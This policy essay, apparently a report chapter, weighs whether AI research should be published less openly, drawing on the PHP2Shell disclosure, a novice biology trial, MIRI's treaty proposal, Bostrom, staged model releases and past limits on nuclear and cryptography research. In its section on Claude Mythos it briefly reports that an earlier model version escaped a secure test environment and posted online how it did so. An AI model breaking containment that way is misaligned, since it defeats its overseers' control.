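The two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let someone without an account run programs on a web server. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the engineer Mihail Kirov describes reporting two problems in the same part of PHP during a 2024 audit, one of them as a crash. Whittaker (2026) explains in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that nobody fixed the bugs found that year because people didn't think attackers could exploit them.

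In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built a working attack on PHP with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. They told PHP's maintainers, and a small group kept it secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

The secret began to leak on 20 October, in three steps that roughly match Bostrom's categories. Reference numbers for the flaws appeared on forums with a rumour that they had the maximum severity score, which drew attention to PHP. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, which showed that the idea worked. The next morning another company, Chainguard, released software that already contained the fix, and anyone could compare it with the old version to get data on what had changed.

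PHP's maintainers released the fixes later that day. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, so some people seem to have known about them before the leak. Large-scale attacks began soon after the fixes came out. This is a general problem with repairing public software, since attackers can use the fix that protects people who install it to find the flaw. The leak and the fixes came only a day apart, so it's hard to tell which did more to encourage attackers.

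Accounts of the damage conflict. According to the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026), the attack ravaged servers, but Whittaker, writing five days earlier, says people had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That would be an odd question after a catastrophe, so Whittaker's account is probably closer to the truth.

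The ten weeks of secrecy seem to have been worthwhile, because the fix was ready when the news got out. The same leak in August would have left website owners with a known attack and no complete defence. But permanent secrecy would have been a bad choice, because Tolmo reports that three teams had independently turned the defect into a working attack within six weeks, and criminals could presumably have done the same.

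The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) lists updates for only four recent release series, although the flaws affected every version of PHP released since 2012. Many servers run older versions. The announcement therefore endangered websites whose owners hadn't updated PHP in years, even though it helped those whose hosting companies install updates promptly.

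The number of findings could matter if people discover flaws faster than they can repair them. Anthropic says that security teams already struggle to check and fix all the bugs that language models find. If that continues, disclosure will help attackers more often, even in computer security, because more of the published flaws will still be unfixed. But the relevant measure would then be the number of unfixed flaws, most of which never appear in an AI paper. A count of AI papers could easily miss both the HAWK attack, which is described in a cryptography paper, and the PHP flaws, which became public through security notices, news reports and blog posts.

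### Combining harmless papers

In both the HAWK and PHP cases, a single finding was clearly sensitive. Another worry is that thousands of individually harmless papers could be dangerous together. No person has time to read them all, but a language model can search a huge literature and might put together a method that no single paper describes. On this view, each additional paper adds a little to the danger.

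Combining old papers can produce new knowledge. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers with almost no citations between them. One group showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and its platelets less likely to clump. The other showed that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have thicker blood and stickier platelets. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help them. A small trial in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in people with the primary form, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

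The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of papers. A collection of *n* papers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the estimated 420,000 AI articles of 2024 form about 88 billion pairs, and doubling the number of articles would roughly quadruple that. Almost all of these pairs are useless, but with so many, a machine that can search them might find something that people have missed. The calculation doesn't show how often the result would be dangerous.

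Language models can also combine facts from separate training documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model inferred that the city was Paris, although no document in that training identified it. The ability was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn something complicated.

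The HAWK attack is a more realistic example. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) emphasises that the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly and required no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos read widely in the published research before finding the attack.

But the model had good guidance on what to look for, because van Gent and Pulles had already explained what finding a symmetry would achieve. Van Gent thinks in hindsight that only one modest step was missing, and Ducas thinks finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. The HAWK result is good evidence that a model can finish solving a problem that experts have nearly solved, but much weaker evidence that a model could assemble a dangerous method from thousands of scattered hints.

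The combination argument also gives little reason to count AI papers. If someone wanted a model to help with a biological weapon, most of the relevant fragments would be in biology and medicine papers. AI research contributes the model that processes them. Even if AI researchers published half as much, the biology papers and the models people have already downloaded would still be available.

Developers can try to keep hazardous text out of a model's training data instead. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models learned much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on 300 million tokens of related text.

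Anthropic reported a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Its filter lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance.

Filtering is attractive because scientists can keep publishing while the model learns less from their work. Its main weakness is that a model can still read a paper that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information included in a request, so a model with a search tool might find and use what the filter had removed. A filter also has to recognise a document as hazardous, so it would do little about the harmless-looking fragments that the combination argument is about.

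### A trial with 153 novices

A person can know how to do something and still be unable to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five biological tasks. Together, the tasks resembled a procedure with both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety classifiers to keep them from blocking answers.

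Three of the tasks made up the core of the procedure. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%), so the models gave no significant advantage. The group without models also bears on premise 4, because access to published knowledge wasn't enough for most beginners. Those 76 people could read scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions, but 71 of them didn't complete the core tasks. Some of the 71 had dropped out or missed too many sessions.

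The models may have helped a little. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

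Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who had the models became less convinced of the models' usefulness over time. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach practical laboratory skills better than text. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors.

The trial found no significant difference between people with and without models, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

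The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. The laboratory was already equipped, the researchers had simplified some tasks, and nobody had to join the separate steps into a complete procedure. But the trial probably also made the models look less useful than they could be, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use them and the models dated from mid-2025. Stronger models have come out since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The best way to update the result would be to repeat the trial with current models.

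Studying people with more experience would also help. Trained biologists can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may be closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone than beginners are. The result is also weak evidence about computer security or cryptography, where the work happens on a computer and a model can do much of it itself.

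## Whether AI research should be published less openly

Premise 5 is that restricting publication would reduce the danger without sacrificing too much. Even the most detailed plan for restricting AI research would leave most of it unrestricted. Its supporters want to ban work that makes general-purpose AI more powerful or cheaper to train, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do that work. Others who favour less openness mainly want companies to hold back the weights of their strongest models for a while. That seems reasonable when a model can find security flaws faster than people can fix them. But neither position is a reason to want fewer AI papers in general.

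### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The team wants to stop everyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

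The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join. Training a model with more than 10²² operations would require permission, and nobody could use more than 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory has roughly that many, according to MIRI's *Summary*. People could keep using existing models.

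These limits wouldn't be enough on their own, because AI also improves through better methods and better chips. The treaty would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model on scattered groups of chips, which inspectors would find harder to monitor
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

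A new international body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities. Doctors could still publish studies like the one on eye screening in India.

The treaty goes much further than restricting publication. Countries couldn't fund, teach or host banned research, or let anyone do it, so a company that did such research would break the rules even if it kept its results secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

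### Why the treaty would ban research

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for doing it anyway. The first is steady algorithmic progress, which they estimate cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years, since 3^4.2 is roughly 100. Developers could then train it without asking permission. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it worked.

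Home computers may take longer to become a problem than they estimate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that small models gained at most 1.5-fold a year from better methods, the same hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. That would still be too soon for a treaty that might have to last for decades.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A government could see steady progress coming and adjust the limits, but a jump might give no warning. This is the best reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting publication in particular, because the transformer spread through a paper.

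Their third reason is that someone might find an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that today's AI depends on. A new approach might need far less computing power, in which case limits on chips would achieve little.

### Who could do the banned research

Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, check where they worked now, and place auditors in some organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would suggest banned research.

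A country could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The treaty relies on their intelligence agencies to make up for this.

Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few people have the necessary skills. They give these estimates for different groups:

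| Group | Estimated number of people |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers critical to building frontier models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't give enough detail. For the smallest group, they cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model.

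Given these numbers, the total volume of papers is a poor guide even for someone who supports the ban. If all 5,000 people at the top companies each published five papers a year, surely far more than they do, they would produce 25,000 papers, or about 6% of the estimated 420,000 AI articles of 2024. The other 94% could double without adding anyone to the group the inspectors most need to watch. A supporter of the ban would learn more from the lists of contributors, but companies might stop publishing those if governments began using them to decide whom to interview.

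People other than today's experts could learn to do the work, though. Millions of people know the basics, and the growth in papers from China and India suggests that many are going further. Most of them couldn't build a frontier model without many chips, which the treaty would control. But an approach that needs little computing power would avoid that control, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue one in secret. The treaty is therefore weakest against the danger described in their third reason.

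The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI models didn't obviously seem capable of doing much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack on HAWK without a specialist in charge. If models can do similar work on training methods, the number of human experts will matter less.

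### Objections to the treaty

The treaty would give governments powers they could abuse, such as tracking researchers and controlling computing centres. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting surveillance and giving up useful AI to prevent something they think is unlikely.

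Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that governments can change their minds quickly after a crisis or a near miss. It suggests that the two countries start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These points make the treaty less far-fetched, but they give no single country much reason to act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

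### Openness and the race between developers

A person can worry about superintelligence and still want most research to be open. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how different kinds of openness would affect two problems: making an advanced AI system do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

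Bostrom's main concern is that openness could make the race to build advanced AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs another six months to make it safe. It could wait and still be ahead if its lead were two years, but with a lead of two months it would fall behind a less careful rival. The leader would face the same problem if a safety measure made its system much slower.

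The six months in Bostrom's hypothetical is close to the lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in 2026. A leading company that paused for that long would lose most or all of its lead. This is a good reason to want longer leads, but leading companies already publish little about their methods, and rivals catch up through distillation and their own research. Publishing less would probably lengthen the lead only slightly.

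Bostrom gives a different verdict on each kind of openness:

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific ideas and code | Good in the near term, riskier as advanced AI approaches | More people benefit, but the race may become closer |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good if they don't reveal too much else | Outsiders can spot mistakes and help |
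| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have more reason to trust each other |

Ideas and code published long before advanced AI arrives would probably have spread by then anyway, so a developer could publish freely at first and stop later. But Bostrom notes that nobody can rely on a promise to share if the developer is free to break it. OpenAI made openness part of its identity when it started in 2015, but by 2023 it wouldn't disclose GPT-4's size.

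Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Talented young researchers want to publish to show other employers what they can do. A company that forbids publishing may have to pay them more or lose them to a company that allows it.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In 2019, OpenAI tried a compromise called staged release with its model GPT-2. It described the model publicly in February but released only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted time to study each version before releasing a bigger one. Four research groups, including one that studies terrorism, worked with OpenAI on questions such as how to recognise text written by the model.

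OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse over those nine months. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and most of those people seemed to know little about the technology. The discussion had declined by the middle of May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention after the announcement had caused the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created a small attention hazard.

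It's hard to tell whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented anything. The model may never have been very dangerous, and public forums wouldn't reveal what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing. Other people could also rebuild it because OpenAI had already described it. A student in Munich rebuilt it and, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish his copy, while two students at Brown University released theirs.

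A developer that publishes its method but withholds the weights is relying on cost to keep others from reproducing the model. Students could afford to rebuild GPT-2 within months, but other groups took nearly two years to match GPT-3. This policy can therefore be almost useless for a small model but quite effective for a large one.

Few companies copied staged release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, most instead tested a model, added safeguards and then released it. Those that tried to delay releasing the weights had trouble keeping them private. Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as an online service in 2022, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

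In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, with much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had when it withheld a model in 2019. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic wanted to give defenders more time.

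If open-weight models were six to seven months behind Mythos Preview, as Epoch AI found for cyber skills in general, anyone could have downloaded a model of similar ability by about November 2026. The delay may have been longer, because rivals can't distil a model without access to it. Either way, defenders got at least several months, and the PHP maintainers needed only ten weeks to prepare their fix.

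Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a 244-page report on the model's abilities and behaviour, and later published the attack on HAWK. The report describes an earlier version that escaped from a secure test environment and posted details online of how it had done so. A count of papers would not show that Anthropic had withheld anything.

Other companies have begun to do the same. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) mentions restrictions on GPT-Rosalind amid wider worries about biology and cybersecurity, and raises the question of who should control access. Anthropic chose its own partners for Mythos Preview, and a partner might be reluctant to criticise the company and risk losing early access. After GPT-2, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested solving this problem with a neutral "staged release board" that would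 decide who gets access first.

### Safety researchers who withhold their own work

Some AI safety researchers don't publish all their findings because they fear companies will use them to build more powerful AI. They argue that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, so even a discovery from safety research may advance capabilities more than safety. For example, studying what happens inside a model could show companies how to make it more capable.

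The safety community has disagreed about openness for at least a decade. Soon after OpenAI's launch, Krakovna (2016) described the disagreement in *Clopen AI* and thought people had good reason to fear that secrecy could concentrate power.

Other safety researchers reply that it's very hard to have an idea that helps a leading company. These companies already have more ideas than they can test, and they lack evidence about which ones work. The heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI is consistent with this. If these researchers are right, someone in their field who has discovered and tested a cheaper way to train models should think hard before publishing it, but publishing a general idea about how models might work is unlikely to do much harm.

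Withholding safety work has its own downside, because a safety method protects people only if developers use it. For example, if O'Brien and colleagues had kept their work on filtering training data to themselves, it would have made only their own small models safer. Safety papers are only 2% or 3% of AI research, so withholding all of them would barely change the number of AI papers.

### Outside checks and concentrated power

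Outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. Bostrom points out that it's easier to fool yourself about whether your system is safe than about how well it works, because you get more objective feedback on performance. Outsiders are less likely to share a company's wishful thinking, and they have less money at stake. They can also check a result quickly when a company shares its code, as happened with the HAWK attack.

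A company can get some of these benefits by sharing its work privately. OpenAI gave its four partners private access to the larger GPT-2 models, under a legal agreement or through a secure connection. But each agreement took a lot of negotiation, and a company can leave out its critics when it chooses partners. Private access is still probably better than full release or complete secrecy for a dangerous model, but using it for ordinary papers would add a lot of work without making anyone safer.

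Outsiders can do more with open weights because they can alter the model and study how it changes. Özcan and colleagues want to keep this benefit by releasing models in tiers, with developers allowed to release a model more openly if they can show that it is safe. They complain that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. As long as that continues, a careful company loses business and the public gains little protection. They also found few studies of the economic benefits of open weights, so it's hard to say how much a stricter policy would cost.

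Some people doubt that open weights add much danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that existing research was too weak to show how much risk open weights added beyond that from older technologies. The criticism was fair in 2024 and still seems fair for biology, where Hong and colleagues' trial with novices was inconclusive. It is harder to defend for computer security after AISI's tests of open-weight models on simulated company networks.

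Openness could also prevent one company from keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that if everyone had AI powers, no small group could have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely but sees a danger in having many powerful AI developers. If a future weapon is cheap to make and very hard to defend against, the chance that someone uses it rises with the number of people who can make it.

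Publishing methods doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. If everyone knows the same methods, computing power matters more, and governments and rich companies have most of it. Bostrom thinks a small group could still reach advanced AI first if the last step turned out to be a clever idea that the group could combine with everyone else's published work.

### Defences and time to adapt

Many people who oppose restriction agree that some AI capabilities are dangerous. They would rather make society harder to attack than try to keep a capability away from attackers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. One example they give is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal. An email provider has much more information, so its filters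 are a better place to stop the attack.

*To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues for using AI as a defence. A model trained on normal activity and known attacks could quickly detect phishing, card fraud or a harmful DNA design. The article argues against relying on export controls and ethical pledges, because AI is easy to copy and spreads too fast for them to keep up.

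Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more groups learn to develop it, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. The better version of the volume argument therefore counts against premise 5, because if more papers from more countries mean that more people can develop AI, they also mean that restriction is less likely to work.

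Nuclear controls are also a poor guide to restricting papers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that these controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They have been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. MIRI replies that AI has a bottleneck too, since Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from a single company, ASML. That is a good answer for training large models, but papers have no comparable bottleneck, because anyone with an internet connection can copy them for free.

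Scher and colleagues agree that better defences are worth building, but they expect AI to produce at least one weapon, perhaps a biological one, that nobody can defend against in time. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the advantage for a while. For example, AI could learn to attack critical computer systems before people have secured them all.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks that trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors indefinitely is unrealistic and would require authoritarian methods. She would concentrate on using what she calls adaptation buffers to prepare society. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely available, as The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview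 *Helen Toner* explains.

Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which roughly indicates how long a buffer lasts. That is long enough to fix many software flaws if people start at once, but much too short to replace the locks in every large building or to develop and distribute a vaccine. Toner's approach therefore works better for computer security than for biology, where Scher and colleagues' objection is more convincing.

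A buffer also works only if people know it has started. When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do and withheld the model, software companies knew they had to hurry. If Anthropic had also kept the model's abilities secret, a rival might have released a similar model before anyone had prepared. Publishing results about dangerous capabilities can therefore make a delay in releasing weights more useful, as long as the results don't include instructions.

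### Why mathematicians may stop sharing problems

Researchers may also become less open for reasons unrelated to danger. On 8 September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned that AI was giving his colleagues a reason to hide what they were working on. AI has become so good at solving mathematical problems that promising problems are now scarcer than solutions. Even a rumour that someone is working on such a problem can lead others to attack it with AI before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians might therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which Tao thinks would reverse centuries of open science and do lasting damage to the field.

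Tao thinks secrecy at AI companies makes this worse. The companies don't disclose which problems their models failed to solve or how the models reached their solutions, so mathematicians can't tell which problems are still hard for AI. At the start of the thread, which Willison (2026) quotes, Tao compares good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining.

Three days later Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. They say that solving a problem used to be a sign that someone had understood something new. By their account, mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the proof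 until students could learn from it, which a company doesn't do if it moves straight on to the next problem.

Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, describes colleagues who have decided to stop posting on arXiv, and admits to telling students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. Auffinger has also seen trainees rush papers online because they were afraid that someone else would finish first. These are one person's observations, and nobody seems to have measured how common either response is. The two responses would affect a count of papers in opposite ways, so the total might hardly change even if mathematicians were sharing much less.

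Many AI researchers face the same incentives as people who work on famous mathematical problems. A student who describes a promising method at a conference may find that someone with more computing power has tested it by the following week. Restrictions on publishing would do nothing about this, and might make it worse by getting people used to secrecy.

Auffinger suggests learning from biology, where researchers had similar fears about sharing data. The Bermuda Principles, which date from the Human Genome Project, asked scientists to make new DNA sequences public quickly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement tried to ensure that data producers got proper recognition, and gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies as well. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent would be for mathematics. An open problem is harder to protect than a dataset, because someone who solves it can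 easily claim to have thought of it independently.

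## What governments can restrict, and what past restrictions achieved

The US government can control chips, access to models and the research it funds much more easily than it can stop people from publishing papers. Scientists and governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. Physicists who withheld their uranium research in 1940 may have kept important findings from Nazi Germany, but they worked in a small field and were motivated by the war. Controls on cryptography lasted much longer and left the public less secure.

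### Directive 189 and the export rules

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union and its allies were getting military technology from US universities. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It says the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as opposed to industrial development or work that a company keeps private. If national security requires control, the agency funding the research has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

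The directive relies on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open publication. The evidence on AI is similar, since companies now catch up mainly by downloading weights, distilling other models and running their own experiments.

The protection covers only federally funded research, a later president could withdraw it, and it allows any restriction that Congress puts into law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and the memorandum circulated with it. But in March, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described the directive as still current, while noting signs that the government might narrow the exemption for riskier projects and partners. In August, the White House's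 *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for closer vetting of research but promised to protect it without slowing it down.

Export law separately protects papers, regardless of who paid for the work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send certain software or technical information abroad, or to share it with a foreigner in the United States. Its regulations don't apply to published information. Under the version of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* in force in August 2026, posting something on a public website counts as publishing it. Researchers who want a manuscript published can also send it to co-authors, a journal or a conference without a licence.

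There are exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The gun exception could be a model for restricting dangerous AI files without restricting papers, because a file containing the weights of a model that can break into computers is more like a gun file than an article about guns.

Keeping research secret can bring it under the export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, results are exempt only if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A laboratory that withholds a dangerous method might therefore need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague, but would not need one if it posted the method online.

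The Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights also exempted openly published weights, so a company could have released its weights to the whole world more easily than to one foreign customer. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the controls applied only to closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

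### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means banning a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Few AI papers could meet that test, since any harm would depend on what some unknown reader did later. A law requiring a licence for every AI paper would be even harder to defend, because it would cover mostly harmless work.

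The government has more power over people who have accepted limits on what they publish. Intelligence officers agree to submit their writing for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who published a book without submitting it. Agencies can also attach conditions to grants, but this gives them little control over companies that build frontier models with private money.

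An appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code can also be protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that model weights qualify, since nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A court might well allow a ban on releasing dangerous weights but reject a ban on the paper that describes them.

### Uranium research, 1939–1946

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The physicist Leo Szilard realised that this might make a bomb possible and asked colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and in April 1939 reported that each split atom releases several neutrons, which could split more atoms. Physicists published about a hundred papers on nuclear fission that year.

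A second attempt in 1940 went better. The American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. The arrangement was voluntary, but most people cooperated because France had fallen and they feared a German bomb. The discoverers of plutonium submitted their results in early 1941 and published them in 1946. The government had imposed its own secrecy well before then.

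The silence may have hurt the German project. Szilard and Enrico Fermi learned that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, but didn't publish this. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that wasn't pure enough and concluded that graphite wouldn't work, so the Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the silence mattered, because some German scientists suspected impurities and the project had other problems.

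In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed from this secrecy that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Contrary to the assumption behind the volume argument, a fall in the number of papers was a sign of danger here.

### The *Progressive* case, 1979

*The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and factory tours. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

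In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article because he thought that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The ban lasted about six months. The publicity encouraged other people to work out the design, and in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by one of them, Charles Hansen. The government dropped the case the next day and the magazine published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

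No country is known to have used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb, which takes an ordinary atomic bomb to set off. The article therefore supplied only a small part of what a country without either bomb would need. Judge Warren temporarily blocked the article under the Atomic Energy Act. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, so a judge asked to block an AI paper would probably have a weaker legal basis than Warren did.

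### Cryptography, 1977–2000

Governments did most serious work on codes until the 1970s, when university researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA), writing as a private citizen, warned that presenting such work at international meetings could break arms export law. The researchers presented it anyway, and Justice Department lawyers concluded the following year that applying that law to cryptographers' ideas would be unconstitutional.

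The NSA then tried persuasion. From the early 1980s, authors could send it their papers before publication, and many did. The agency could ask for changes but couldn't require them. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the paper got out anyway when someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

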